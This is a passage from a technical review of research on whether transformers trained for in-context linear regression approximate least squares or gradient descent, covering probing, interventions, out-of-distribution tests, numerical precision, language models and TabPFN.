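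This is a good argument against plain gradient descent, but it doesn't leave the closed form as the only alternative. The values of V are so close to 1 that a short polynomial is a good substitute for division. For V between 0.6 and 1.4,

1 + (1 − V) + (1 − V)² + (1 − V)³

differs from 1/V by at most 2.6% of its value. The error of four gradient steps is small for the same reason. Training on prompts whose input variance differs by a factor of 100 would make such a shortcut much harder.

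Hagiwara acknowledges that part of the July network's computation remains unexplained. The one output that matched the construction was close to the least-squares prediction, but the full network's prediction was closer, so something else was improving the fit. The July results were similar without the l1 penalty. The November paper leaves that case for later work and suggests that the network's small size may favor the closed form, and that larger networks might use gradient descent.

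The results are therefore a weak guide to a 12-layer model on 20-dimensional tasks. With one variable, there is only one number to divide by and no matrix to invert. A network with layer normalization also won't necessarily use it to divide. When von Oswald and colleagues added it to their shallow linear-attention models, the models did worse than gradient descent. They placed it before attention, so it rescaled the data before the layer had computed anything to divide by.

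### Looking for intermediate results

If a network runs a known method, its activations should contain the method's intermediate quantities. Akyürek and colleagues looked for two such quantities, Xᵀy (k times the averaging estimate) and the least-squares weights, in a transformer trained on four-dimensional tasks.

The researchers froze the transformer and trained a small model, or probe, to predict each quantity from the vectors at one layer. The probe took a weighted average of these vectors over the positions in the prompt, using learned weights that were the same for every prompt. It then applied either a linear map or a small neural network. They trained separate probes for each layer and each number of examples.

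Neither Xᵀy nor the least-squares weights were easy to recover at the input. Xᵀy became recoverable at about layer 7 and the weights at about layer 12. Neural-network probes were more accurate than linear ones for both, so the transformer does not store either quantity as a plain list of numbers, whereas the constructions do. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) also found that some neurons encoded the task's weight nonlinearly in a two-layer transformer for in-context regression, trained with a method that encourages modular structure.

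A powerful probe might do the regression itself instead of reading out an answer the transformer has computed. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained another transformer on tasks in which every weight was 1, then probed it on prompts with random weights. Probes on this model had much larger errors, so their success depends on what the transformer has learned.

But this control is fairly easy to pass. A model trained with fixed weights can predict perfectly by adding up the query's coordinates, so it does not need to keep any information about the examples. A stricter control would be a network that keeps the examples but does not use them for regression.

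The order of the two results fits both the closed form and iterative methods. The closed form first computes Xᵀy and then multiplies it by an inverse. Gradient descent from zero and Newton's iteration also start with a multiple of Xᵀy and end with the least-squares weights. The construction of Bai and colleagues uses only gradient steps, yet a probe would find the same sequence there, because every position holds approximately the ridge weights at the second-to-last layer.

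Finding Xᵀy is at most weak evidence against methods that do not need it, such as updating the weights directly after each example. Separating the closed form from gradient descent would require probing for something that only one of them computes, such as the inverse matrix for the closed form or the particular sequence of partly converged estimates for gradient descent. Akyürek and colleagues did not test for these.

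### Changing the encoded weight

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. A stronger test is to change the encoded quantity and see whether the prediction changes to match.

In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) ran this test on the task y = wx with a single input variable. They trained 25 transformers with one to five layers and widths from 2 to 32, all without layer normalization. The larger models usually encoded w, in most cases linearly, while many of the smaller ones did not encode it. In the best models, the predictions and the encoding of w improved together with more examples.

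The researchers then overwrote the part of the activations that represented w with the values for w = 0.5, and computed the weight implied by the model's output. The results were:

- In 4 of the 25 models, the implied weight changed to 0.5 as intended.
- In 5 models, the change worked partly. Where the model encoded the square of w, the implied weights included both 0.5 and −0.5, which have the same square.
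- In 16 models, it failed.

A failure does not prove that the model ignores w, because the model may also store w in a form or place that the change missed. But a model can make correct predictions without computing w. Kantamneni and colleagues give the example of one pair (x_1, y_1) and a query x_2. The model can compute w = y_1/x_1 and multiply it by x_2, or it can compute the ratio x_2/x_1 and multiply it by the known label y_1. In more dimensions, a network could similarly work out how much weight to give each label without estimating w.

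The four successes are good evidence that those models use an internal estimate of w. They do not show how the models obtained the estimate, because the closed form and gradient descent both produce one and then multiply it by the query.

Interventions can also test more detailed accounts of how models represent tasks. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studies models that represent the current task as a mixture of several known tasks. Replacing the internal mixture with a randomly chosen one moved the outputs toward the predictions for the new mixture, reducing the root-mean-square difference from 2.8 to 1.1 in one experiment. In control tests that assigned the wrong directions to the tasks, the outputs did not follow the chosen mixture. This supports the account, though the remaining difference is large enough that the account may be incomplete.

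Even a successful intervention may be consistent with more than one algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to output 1 when exactly one of two bits is 1. Many different parts of this network reproduced its behavior perfectly on their own, and each part had several valid interpretations. This ambiguity could be far greater in a 12-layer transformer.

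Hagiwara's small networks would allow a sharper test than either paper reports. An experimenter could replace the standard deviation in the last layer normalization with its average over many prompts. If the network divides by V in that layer normalization, the slope would become C times a constant, as after one gradient step, and the November network's error should rise from 0.000058 to about 0.04. If the error hardly changed, the network must be correcting for V somewhere else.

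## Do transformers still match least squares on unfamiliar prompts?

Most of the comparisons so far used test prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. On such prompts, a network that runs least squares and a network that has only fitted the training distribution can make the same predictions. Prompts from other distributions can distinguish the two, because the least-squares formula does not depend on the distribution of the examples. With enough noiseless examples, it returns w exactly, whatever the size, direction or correlation of the inputs.

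With least squares, multiplying every label by c also multiplies the prediction by c. Multiplying every input by c, including the query, leaves the prediction unchanged if the labels stay the same.

Breaking the label rule rules out more methods than breaking the input rule. Averaging, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, gradient descent from zero and Newton's iteration all predict a weighted sum of the labels, with weights that depend only on the inputs. They all obey the label rule, so a network that breaks it is not running any of them exactly. A network that breaks only the input rule could still be running an iterative method tuned to inputs of the usual size. For example, multiplying the inputs by c multiplies the matrix S by c², and gradient descent with a fixed step size then converges more slowly or diverges.

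### Changing the size and spread of the inputs

Garg and colleagues tested their standard 20-dimensional model on prompts in which they multiplied either the weights w or all the inputs by a constant. Both changes multiply the labels by the same constant, so any difference between them comes from the inputs. With 40 examples, the errors were:

| Factor | Predicting zero | Model, weights scaled | Model, inputs scaled |
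|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

These errors are squared errors divided by d, so predicting zero scores the square of the factor instead of 1.

The model still predicts accurately when the regression weights differ from those in training. When they are three times as large, its squared error is 0.3% of the outputs' variance. The error would have stayed at 0.06% if the model followed the label rule exactly, so the model already deviates from it slightly.

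Scaling the inputs increases the error much more. At a factor of 3, the error is 6% of the outputs' variance. At 1/3, it is almost three times the error of predicting zero. Slow convergence cannot explain the result at 1/3, because gradient descent that stops too early on small inputs makes predictions that are too small, which are still better than predicting zero. Scaling only the query to between a sixteenth and twice its usual size changes the error little.

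In another test, the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. Their variances along 20 randomly chosen directions were proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on down to 1/400, and the average squared length of an input stayed the same. The model matched least squares up to 10 examples, but then its error leveled off, whereas the error of least squares reaches zero at 20. The ten directions with the most variance contain 97% of the total, so the model could be using an iterative method that has converged along those directions but not along the others. Larger networks did considerably better on such prompts, even where they did little better on ordinary ones.

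The model did well when all of a prompt's inputs came from a random 10-dimensional subspace. Its error was 0.036 with 10 examples, 0.0014 with 20 and 0.00057 with 40. Such prompts almost never occur in training. From the eleventh example on, each new input is a linear combination of earlier ones, whereas in training this happens only from the twenty-first. This is good evidence that the model's method works beyond typical training prompts.

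### Directions that never occur in training

Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, reversed this last experiment. They trained a GPT-2-style transformer in 20 dimensions, drawing the inputs for every prompt from the same 10-dimensional subspace. The model was accurate on new prompts from that subspace. Its error rose sharply on inputs from the orthogonal 10-dimensional subspace, although least squares works equally well in both.

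When the researchers blended the two kinds of input, the error rose gradually as the unfamiliar share increased. The model also did not match least squares applied only to the familiar part of each input. Restricting the weights w, instead of the inputs, to a subspace during training gave very similar results.

How much this failure shows about the algorithm depends on where it occurs. Rotating the unfamiliar subspace onto the familiar one turns every unfamiliar prompt into an ordinary training prompt with the same labels. So the network already has a computation that would solve these problems if the inputs were rotated first.

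Nothing in training pushes the network to supply those coordinates. Inputs and labels enter through the same linear map, with each label in the first slot of a vector of zeros. The training loss therefore depends on how the map treats only 11 of the 20 dimensions, the 10 of the training subspace and the first coordinate axis. The experiment shows that the network as a whole, unlike least squares, does not treat all directions alike, but it doesn't show whether the computation on familiar inputs resembles least squares.

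Hill and colleagues also argue that transformers fail to match least squares on familiar prompts. Once the examples determine w, the error of least squares is several orders of magnitude below the transformer's. This rules out exact least squares but not a good approximation. Without noise, the only error in least squares is the computer's rounding error, so any approximate method will seem inaccurate by comparison. Ridge regression was also orders of magnitude worse than least squares in the same comparison.

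A pattern in the network's activations marked familiar prompts. It appeared in the final vectors at the input positions, just before the network turns them into predictions. When the main directions of these vectors were computed for each prompt, two directions dominated on familiar prompts and were nearly the same for every prompt. On prompts from the unfamiliar subspace, the vectors spread over more directions, which varied from prompt to prompt.

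The researchers turned this into a detector by measuring how closely a prompt's first two directions matched the usual ones. They set it to accept about 95% of familiar prompts. It accepted 94% of new prompts of the familiar kind and 19% of prompts from the other subspace. A second model was trained on the whole space, so both kinds of prompt were familiar, and the detector accepted 91% and 93% of them, respectively.

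Prediction error also tended to be lower when the match was closer. But the correlation was calculated across both kinds of prompt, so some of it reflects the difference between the two groups. The pattern could help flag unfamiliar prompts, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm the network uses, since a network that encodes its inputs badly would produce unusual activations whatever it computes afterward.

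### Larger labels and numerical precision

Numerical software solves least squares almost to the computer's rounding error, for problems of any scale. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) tested transformers against that standard, using 20 noiseless examples in 5 dimensions. At first, adding layers reduced the error faster than adding gradient steps would, as Fu and colleagues had also found. But going from 32 to 64 layers made little difference, and the mean squared error stalled near 10⁻⁸. Gradient descent reduces it to about 10⁻¹⁴, the limit of the 32-bit arithmetic in these experiments.

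A squared error of 10⁻⁸ means a typical miss of 0.0001, which hardly matters for most statistical purposes. But if every layer ran another step of a convergent method, the error should keep falling with depth. The stall may come partly from training. Liu and colleagues tried a different architecture that can carry out gradient descent almost exactly, and with ordinary training it did no better than a transformer. In a simpler task, they traced the problem to random variation between training batches, which obscures the small corrections needed for high precision.

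A second experiment tested the label rule, under which labels ten times as large give errors ten times as large. The researchers trained a 12-layer transformer and then multiplied the true weights by ten, without changing the distribution of the inputs. Under the rule, the mean squared error should have risen 100-fold, but it rose by a factor of 10⁸. The extra factor of a million is equally strong evidence against the transformer using gradient descent, Newton's iteration or least squares, at least for labels of this size.

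Part of the difficulty is multiplication, which all of these methods need. Two-layer transformers learned to copy numbers between positions and to apply linear maps with an error of about 10⁻⁸. Even eight-layer transformers only got the error down to 10⁻⁶ when multiplying pairs of numbers.

Liu and colleagues also prove that a single softmax attention head cannot square its inputs exactly. In a causally masked prompt, the first position can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the head's output there is a fixed linear function of the input, which cannot equal the square. The theorem covers one attention head without a feed-forward network, which can approximate products well over a limited range. It is therefore an argument against exact computation at every scale, but not against accurate computation on typical prompts.

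### Why predictions stop growing with the labels

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, studied the same weakness on a simpler task, with one input variable, a slope and an intercept. They trained a 12-layer transformer with inputs and both coefficients between −1 and 1, then widened the range of the coefficients. The mean squared errors were:

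| Largest coefficient | Predicting zero | Transformer | Nadaraya–Watson smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.000009 | 0.023 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.62 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 11 | 4.29 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 44 | 27.06 | 2.75 |

Least squares is exact in every row. The smoother's error grows about 120-fold from top to bottom, close to the 100-fold growth that comes from larger outputs alone. The transformer's error grows by a factor of three million. The transformer is still more accurate than the smoother at twice the training range, but less accurate at three times that range.

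Naim and colleagues call this a cliff-shaped collapse, but the decline is less abrupt when the error is measured relative to the size of the outputs. The error is 2% of the mean squared output at twice the training range, 15% at three times and 65% at ten times.

The same decline appeared for polynomials up to degree 6 and for nonlinear functions of ten variables. In the ten-variable case, the normalized error was 0.23 on familiar prompts. It rose to 0.79 when the outputs were ten times as large and to 0.77 when the inputs were only three times as large, so changing the inputs again did more harm than changing the outputs.

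Naim and colleagues identify two causes in the architecture. The first is the layer normalization that GPT-2-style networks apply just before reading out the prediction. It limits a vector of 256 numbers to a length of at most 16, before a learned rescaling and shift that are the same for every prompt. The prediction is a linear function of the resulting vector, so its size has a fixed bound. Least-squares predictions have no bound, so no such network can match least squares on all prompts, however it is trained. In the experiments, predictions leveled off at fixed values as the query moved away from the training range.

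Removing this normalization did not solve the problem. A model trained without it had an error of 0.0000044 within the training range, 0.63 at three times the range and 36 at ten times. These errors were about the same as before or slightly worse. When the researchers multiplied all of a prompt's labels by a growing factor, both models' predictions grew more slowly than the labels. So the final normalization was not just limiting the size of otherwise correct predictions.

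The second proposed cause is that attention concentrates on too few positions. If one position's score exceeds all others by at least Δ, softmax attention gives it a weight of at least

1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ)),

where n is the number of positions. With 80 positions and Δ = 6, the weight is at least 84%, which leaves little for the rest of the prompt. The researchers measured the effective number of positions that each first-layer head read, defined as one divided by the sum of the squared attention weights. It fell to about 1.8 on average when they drew queries from nine times the training range.

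The evidence for this second cause is weaker. The researchers measured the concentration while moving the query, but the errors in the table come from larger coefficients. Flattening a trained model's attention weights did not help, nor did training with flatter attention from the start. Models with linear attention also degraded, although they have no softmax to concentrate the weights. So concentrated attention may accompany the failure without being its main cause.

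A model trained on inputs between 0 and 1 also failed on inputs between −1 and 0, which are no larger in magnitude, so size is not the only problem. A bound on the predictions cannot explain this failure, but we would expect it if training had shaped the network only for the inputs it received.

### Prompts designed to mislead

Adversarial prompts are another way to compare two methods outside the training distribution. In *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024) altered a few examples in a prompt to force a model to output a chosen wrong number. If two models run the same algorithm, a prompt that forces one to give a certain answer should force the other to give the same answer.

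If a method obeys the label rule, its prediction is a weighted sum Σ_i a_i y_i, so adding δ to y_1 moves the prediction by a_1 δ. Unless a_1 is zero, an attacker can therefore force any chosen prediction by changing that one label. Anwar and colleagues prove this for a trained linear-attention layer and note that least squares has the same weakness. In 8-layer GPT-2-style transformers, changing one input could force the chosen prediction, but an attack on the labels generally had to change several at once. This is further evidence that these transformers respond less than proportionally to very large labels.

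Prompts built to make one step of gradient descent predict a chosen wrong answer also made the GPT-2-style transformers inaccurate, but did not lead them to that answer. The transformers matched least squares only partly. On prompts built to mislead least squares, only some transformers still made predictions similar to those of least squares. The two disagreed much more on prompts built to mislead the transformers. For both kinds of prompt, the disagreement grew as the chosen answer moved further from the right one.

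A control experiment makes these results harder to interpret. Anwar and colleagues also tried the prompts on pairs of transformers that differed only in their random starting weights. The prompts transferred well between small models with 3 or 6 layers and poorly between larger ones, although the larger models were about equally accurate on ordinary prompts. They note that the models might run different algorithms, or the same algorithm with different internal settings. Prompts could therefore transfer poorly even between two networks that both approximate least squares, so poor transfer between a network and least squares is only weak evidence that the network does something else.

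### What the best possible training would give

One reply to these failures is that nobody trained the models to do well on unfamiliar prompts. Zhao describes in-context learning as amortized Bayesian inference, in which the network learns an inference rule once, during training, and reuses it on every prompt. The rule is efficient on familiar tasks but inherits the assumptions of the training data.

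Hill and colleagues' experiment with restricted weights shows how this works. If w always lies in one 10-dimensional subspace during training, the Bayes-optimal predictor fits only ten weights and ignores the rest of each input. If we then test it on a w at right angles to that subspace, the labels are unrelated to the parts of the inputs it uses, so they act as pure noise. By the earlier formula for the effect of noise on least squares, fitting ten weights to 40 such examples adds 10/(40 − 11) ≈ 0.34 times the error of predicting zero, so even a perfectly trained transformer would have 1.34 times that error.

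The argument is weaker when the training inputs are restricted. Minimum-norm least squares is Bayes-optimal on those training prompts and also correct on the unfamiliar ones, but many other predictors have the same training loss and are wrong on unfamiliar prompts. The transformer's failure on these prompts shows that training did not select least squares.

Trained transformers can also do better than the Bayes-optimal predictor outside the training distribution. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) describes transformers trained on regression tasks whose weight vectors w all came from a cap on a sphere. When the true w lies outside the cap, the Bayes-optimal predictor can at best choose the vector inside the cap that is closest to w. If the angle between these two vectors is 60 degrees, the error is already as large as for predicting zero, however many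 examples the prompt contains.

Transformers trained on caps of less than about 120 degrees performed well only inside the cap, though with caps of 45 degrees or more they did better outside it than the Bayes-optimal predictor. Those trained on caps below about 90 degrees also beat least squares on short prompts from inside the cap, because they used the restricted range of w. Their reliance on that range also caused their failure on unfamiliar prompts.

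Theory for linear attention supports this. *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks in-Context* (2025) derives an error term that grows as the test tasks differ more in structure from the training tasks. The orthogonal subspaces used by Hill and colleagues are the extreme case, since they share no direction with the training subspace.

### Training on more varied prompts

Varying the input covariance during training does not help a single linear-attention layer much with unfamiliar covariances, because the layer can store only one correction matrix. But Zhang and colleagues report that large nonlinear transformers trained this way are more robust to changes in covariance.

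*Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports a similar improvement in 8 dimensions. For each training prompt, the variance of each input coordinate was drawn between 0 and 2. The test prompts included inputs with a variance of 4 in every direction, outside the training range. Training on varied input variances favors a network that computes the correction from each prompt, as least squares does.

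Training on a wider range of values can make a transformer less accurate. Naim and colleagues trained one model with inputs and coefficients between −10 and 10. On coefficients up to 10, its error was 0.49, compared with 27 for the original model. On coefficients up to 1, its error was 0.13, compared with 0.000009 for the original model, and more than a quarter of the error of predicting zero. With a training range of −100 to 100, the errors were very large even on coefficients well inside the range. An exact least-squares method would not have this trade-off.

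A more drastic remedy is to teach the network the algorithm directly. Liu and colleagues trained three-layer models to output the gradient for a given set of examples and a current estimate of w. An ordinary program then used these outputs to take gradient steps until the estimate stopped changing. They used two architectures built entirely from additions and multiplications. One was linear attention, and the other was a gated convolution, which combines numbers from different positions using fixed weights and then multiplies the results. With a training method designed for high precision, both reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹², compared with 10⁻⁸ for the transformers.

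Only the gated convolution also did much better on unfamiliar prompts. With larger labels, its error grew about 10,000 times less than the transformer's. The linear-attention model did almost as badly as the transformer, and its estimates eventually diverged, even though linear attention can express a gradient step exactly. An architecture that can run the right algorithm may still learn a version that works only on familiar prompts. The gated convolution's success depended on the researchers supplying the algorithm, so it is not evidence about what a transformer learns from prompts alone.

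### Which explanations remain

GPT-2-style transformers do not implement least squares exactly. Their final normalization bounds their predictions, and their errors on familiar prompts are far above rounding error. The label tests also rule out exact gradient descent and exact Newton's iteration.

Fitting the training distribution alone would explain the transformers' failures but not all of their successes. The model of Garg and colleagues stayed accurate on inputs from random subspaces and when the examples and the query lay in different orthants. With enough training tasks, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues did far better on new tasks than the Bayes-optimal predictor for their training data.

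The best explanation is that transformers approximate least squares within a limited range of prompts. The range depends on the sizes, directions and correlations in the training prompts, and different networks fail in different ways outside it. Several procedures inside the network could produce this behavior, including steps like those of GD++ that are accurate only for inputs of roughly the usual size. More varied training can widen the range, but a final normalization limits how large a network's predictions can be, so the error must grow as labels increase beyond that limit.

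## What do the regression results say about language models?

The transformers in the previous sections were mostly small, and researchers trained them only on regression prompts. A language model learns to predict text, which contains lists of numerical inputs and outputs only by chance, and this training does not specifically require least squares.

A regression transformer receives 4.5 as a number, while a language model receives it as tokens, the pieces of text it reads and writes. A language model's usual training loss also does not directly encode numerical distance, as *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2026) points out. If the right token is 7, the loss depends only on the probability the model gave to 7, so it is the same whether the remaining probability went to 8 or to 2.

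### Early tests

Bhattamishra and colleagues chose functions of bits partly because language models can take 0s and 1s directly as input. In one experiment, they froze GPT-2's pretrained weights and trained only new input and output layers. On conjunctions, this model did better than nearest neighbors and much better than a transformer with fixed random weights, but much worse than transformers whose weights were all trained.

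The same frozen GPT-2 was almost perfect on the task where the correct label is that of the nearest neighbor. Some of its attention heads attended mainly to the label of the most similar earlier input. Since the attention weights were frozen, this mechanism must come from training on text. The new input layer did help, because it could learn to present the bits in a form that suited these heads.

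The researchers also gave such prompts as plain text to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B. With up to 7 bits, all three were at least about as accurate as nearest neighbors. With 15 bits, GPT-4 was still slightly more accurate than nearest neighbors. Each accuracy was measured on only 100 prompts, so the standard error is about four percentage points and a slight lead is weak evidence of a real difference. Nearest neighbors is also a weak baseline on conjunctions, where fully trained transformers made no errors.

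Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, tested 12 language models on numerical regression with 50 examples per prompt. In one task, the output depended linearly on one of three inputs. The mean absolute errors were:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

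Claude 3 was about as accurate as the data allowed. The researchers rounded the inputs to two decimals, which changes each input by 0.0025 on average. The true weights average 50, so rounding alone causes an error of about 0.125.

Vacareanu and colleagues compared language models with an "average" baseline that predicts the mean label, and every language model beat it. They did not test the averaging estimator, but by the earlier error formula, it would miss by about 10 on this task, where a typical output has a magnitude of about 40. Claude 3 and GPT-4 therefore predicted much more accurately than the averaging estimator would have.

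The regression results do not show that the models were running least squares. With 50 nearly exact examples and three inputs, all accurate methods make almost the same predictions. A model could also have noticed which input mattered and divided a label by that input to get its coefficient. The models' explanations don't settle the question, because they sometimes didn't match the models' predictions.

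Some language models of that time could not do in-context regression well. *Learning vs Retrieval* (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3 70B with ridge regression and random forests, but left out smaller models such as Mistral 7B because they were too inaccurate.

### Newer models and the names of variables

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3.5-397B, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Stronger models have appeared since, but these five are far more capable than the models of 2024. The test used 20 real datasets from nine scientific fields, with 4 to 30 input variables. The researchers gave the same examples to seven standard machine-learning methods.

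The main measure was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the mean label. The best three standard methods were TabPFN, a transformer trained on synthetic tables, and two tree-based methods.

When the prompts named the variables, the language models had a median R² of 0.35 with five examples, while the three best standard methods scored −0.08. With 100 examples, the scores were almost equal, at 0.87 and 0.85.

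Without the column names, the language models' score with five examples dropped to about zero. The models were then comparable to the standard methods with five or ten examples, but less accurate than TabPFN with 25 or more. Their advantage on short prompts therefore came mostly from using the names to interpret the numbers. Attaching the same names to the wrong columns removed most of the benefit.

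Memorization is unlikely to explain the result. Some of the datasets may have been in the language models' training text, but with five examples the models were also ahead on all six datasets released after their training ended.

Another experiment tested how the models combine names with examples. It used 25 known formulas, such as the one for how far a beam bends, which depends much more on the beam's depth than on its width. The two inputs were equal in every example, so the examples could not show which one mattered more. For a linear formula, this is like the earlier case where the only input is (1, 1) with label 3, and any pair of weights that adds up to 3 fits.

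With neutral names, the models typically showed no preference between the two inputs. Minimum-norm least squares would also weight the inputs equally, (1.5, 1.5) in the earlier case, but so would any other method that treats them alike. With real names, predictions followed the formula, and swapping the names usually swapped the roles of the inputs. The names therefore worked like a prior centered on a nonzero weight vector.

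Ma and colleagues then added examples that contradicted the names, and the predictions gradually shifted toward the examples. They fitted a model of Bayesian updating to prompts in which at most 5 of the 20 examples contradicted the names, then used it to predict the names' influence at four higher counts. The predicted and measured influence had a correlation of at least 0.87 for four of the five language models. This is modest evidence, because almost any two steadily falling curves correlate strongly when compared at four points.

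The strength of the prior also varied widely, from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash, on a scale where 0 means the names have no effect and 1 means the examples have no effect. Regression transformers trained on the same distribution of tasks should approach the same prior, but language models have no shared task distribution, so a result about one model's prior may not hold for another.

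### Do simple classifiers beat prompted models?

de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four older language models on nine tasks, mostly yes-or-no questions about strings of symbols, mazes and graphs. The paper concludes that in-context learning fits the mathematical definition of learning but generalizes poorly. It also states that traditional baselines beat the language models' average in half of the tasks.

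The paper's results table gives baselines for five tasks, and they win in three. For each task, de Wynter tried a decision tree, nearest neighbors and a small neural network, and reported the best. The figures are percentages of correct answers, with the language models using their best prompts:

| Task | Best baseline | Language models, average | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 95 | 80 | 90 |
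| Finding a pattern | 87 | 94 | 96 |
| Recognizing a reversed string | 72 | 61 | 77 |
| Checking stack operations | 72 | 73 | 92 |
| Checking a vending machine's balance | 84 | 81 | 94 |

The best language model beats the baseline on every task except parity. The baseline for parity is the small neural network, which scores 95%, the highest possible score because 5% of the labels were deliberately wrong.

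The comparison also favors the baselines, because they trained on 2,000 examples and the prompts contained at most 100. It shows that a classifier with plenty of data can beat a prompted model, but not that the classifier learns more from the same examples. When Ma and colleagues gave both the same examples, the language models did at least as well as the standard methods if they were also given the variables' names.

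In the same paper, accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 examples, far more than the handful that prompts often contain. When there were many examples, replacing the instructions with random words reduced accuracy only slightly, so the models were learning from the examples themselves. Accuracy fell when the test inputs came from a different distribution, as it does for regression transformers, and it fell most when the models wrote out intermediate steps.

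The four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5. The study excluded models trained to reason at length before answering. De Wynter expects those models to do better but still be sensitive to changes in distribution.

### Do language models learn by gradient descent?

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, claimed that language models learn from a prompt by implicit gradient descent. Their argument starts from a linear layer with weight matrix W_0. One gradient step on a set of examples adds a matrix of the form Σ_i e_i x_iᵀ, where e_i is the error signal for example i times the step size. For a new input q, the layer's output is then

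W_0 q + Σ_i e_i (x_i·q).

The sum has the form of linear attention, with x_i as keys and e_i as values. Dai and colleagues use the same identity but start from attention and derive a weight update. The examples in a prompt contribute Σ_i V_i (K_i·Q) to the output of a linear-attention layer, which equals (Σ_i V_i K_iᵀ)Q. They call the matrix Σ_i V_i K_iᵀ a "meta-gradient" update to the layer's weights.

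The identity between attention and gradient descent cannot show that a model learned in training to reduce errors on the examples, because it holds even if the attention layer's weights are random. In a gradient step on the squared error, e_i is the error of the current prediction for example i, but the values V_i in an attention layer don't have to measure any error. The construction of von Oswald and colleagues supports a stronger claim, because its values are the actual errors and the trained weights match it.

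Dai and colleagues also compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, in which training on the examples changes the model's weights. Blaine, who runs the interest group AI Safety Tokyo, criticizes this comparison in *Gradient Descent in Activation Space: A Tale of Two Papers*. The fine-tuning took a single step, used the examples in the same order and changed only the key and value matrices. Several of the similarities that Dai and colleagues list follow from these choices.

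The paper's best evidence is that the updates it attributes to the prompt are more similar to fine-tuning updates than random updates are. But the prompt and fine-tuning both improve the model, while a random update usually makes it worse, so some similarity is likely whatever the mechanism. The attention patterns also had a cosine similarity of at most 0.687, where identical patterns would give 1.

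Shen and colleagues (2023) found that in-context learning in pretrained language models behaves differently from gradient descent, including in how sensitive it is to the order of the examples. A gradient step on all the examples at once adds up their contributions, so their order has no effect. A model whose predictions depend on order is therefore not just taking such steps, though it could be doing something like online gradient descent, which does depend on order.

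De Wynter found that shuffling the examples changed average accuracy only slightly. This is compatible with Shen and colleagues' findings, because many individual predictions can change while the average stays the same. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* that earlier work had reported differences in how the two methods generalize.

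Blaine's broader objection is that the good evidence for gradient descent comes from toy models. When a prompt lists some countries with their capitals and then asks for the capital of Germany, the examples only show what kind of answer to give, and the model recalls the fact from its training. But a regression prompt contains all the information the model needs about the function. This objection is weaker for the experiments on new numerical or bit functions, where language models do have to learn the rule from the prompt.

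Blaine accepts the match between one linear-attention layer and one gradient step but is less convinced by GD++, whose extra parameters make it easier to fit to a network. Blaine also asks why GD++ appears in two-layer models but not in one-layer models. GD++ changes the inputs to make the next step more effective, so it can't help a one-layer model, which takes only one step.

One reader replied that language models do seem to refine their predictions from layer to layer. The evidence is that later layers predict the next token better when a separate readout is trained for each layer. Blaine answered that this would happen in any network whose later layers compute more useful features. A single readout that worked at every layer would be better evidence, but a readout becomes somewhat less accurate when moved to a different layer. Fu and colleagues also trained a new readout for each layer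 of their regression transformer, so the same caution applies. However, they also compared each layer's errors with those of specific algorithms.

### Transformers trained on synthetic tables

TabPFN is a much closer practical counterpart to the regression experiments than language models are. Like the model of Garg and colleagues, it trains on artificial datasets. It then takes the labeled rows of a new table as input and predicts the missing labels without updating its weights. Its training data include many kinds of relationships, not just linear ones, and columns of categories as well as numbers.

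Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) describes the version released in September 2026, which accepts up to a million rows and has 220 million parameters, compared with 9.5 million for the model of Garg and colleagues. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the previous version.

On TabArena, a benchmark of 51 prediction tasks, a variant of TabPFN-3.5 that does extra computation for each dataset ranks first among 89 methods. It beats the best method that is not a pretrained table model on 96% of the data splits. The benchmark also includes nearest neighbors and logistic regression, the standard linear model for classification (*Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, 2026), so the variant ranks above both.

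A linear model can still do better on a particular dataset. *Robust Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) compares an earlier version of TabPFN with logistic regression by how often each ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Logistic regression scored 1.000 on one dataset, where TabPFN scored 0.952, but TabPFN scored higher on a breast cancer dataset, 0.885 to 0.852. If the true relationship is close to linear and there are few examples, a method that assumes linearity has an advantage over one that must allow for many other kinds of function.

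TabPFN-3.5 also guards against one weakness of regression transformers. Garg and colleagues' model became inaccurate when all the inputs were three times as large as in training. TabPFN-3.5 rescales each column to a standard spread and records each value's rank within it. Multiplying a column by three changes neither the rescaled values nor the ranks, so the network doesn't have to learn to ignore the change in scale.

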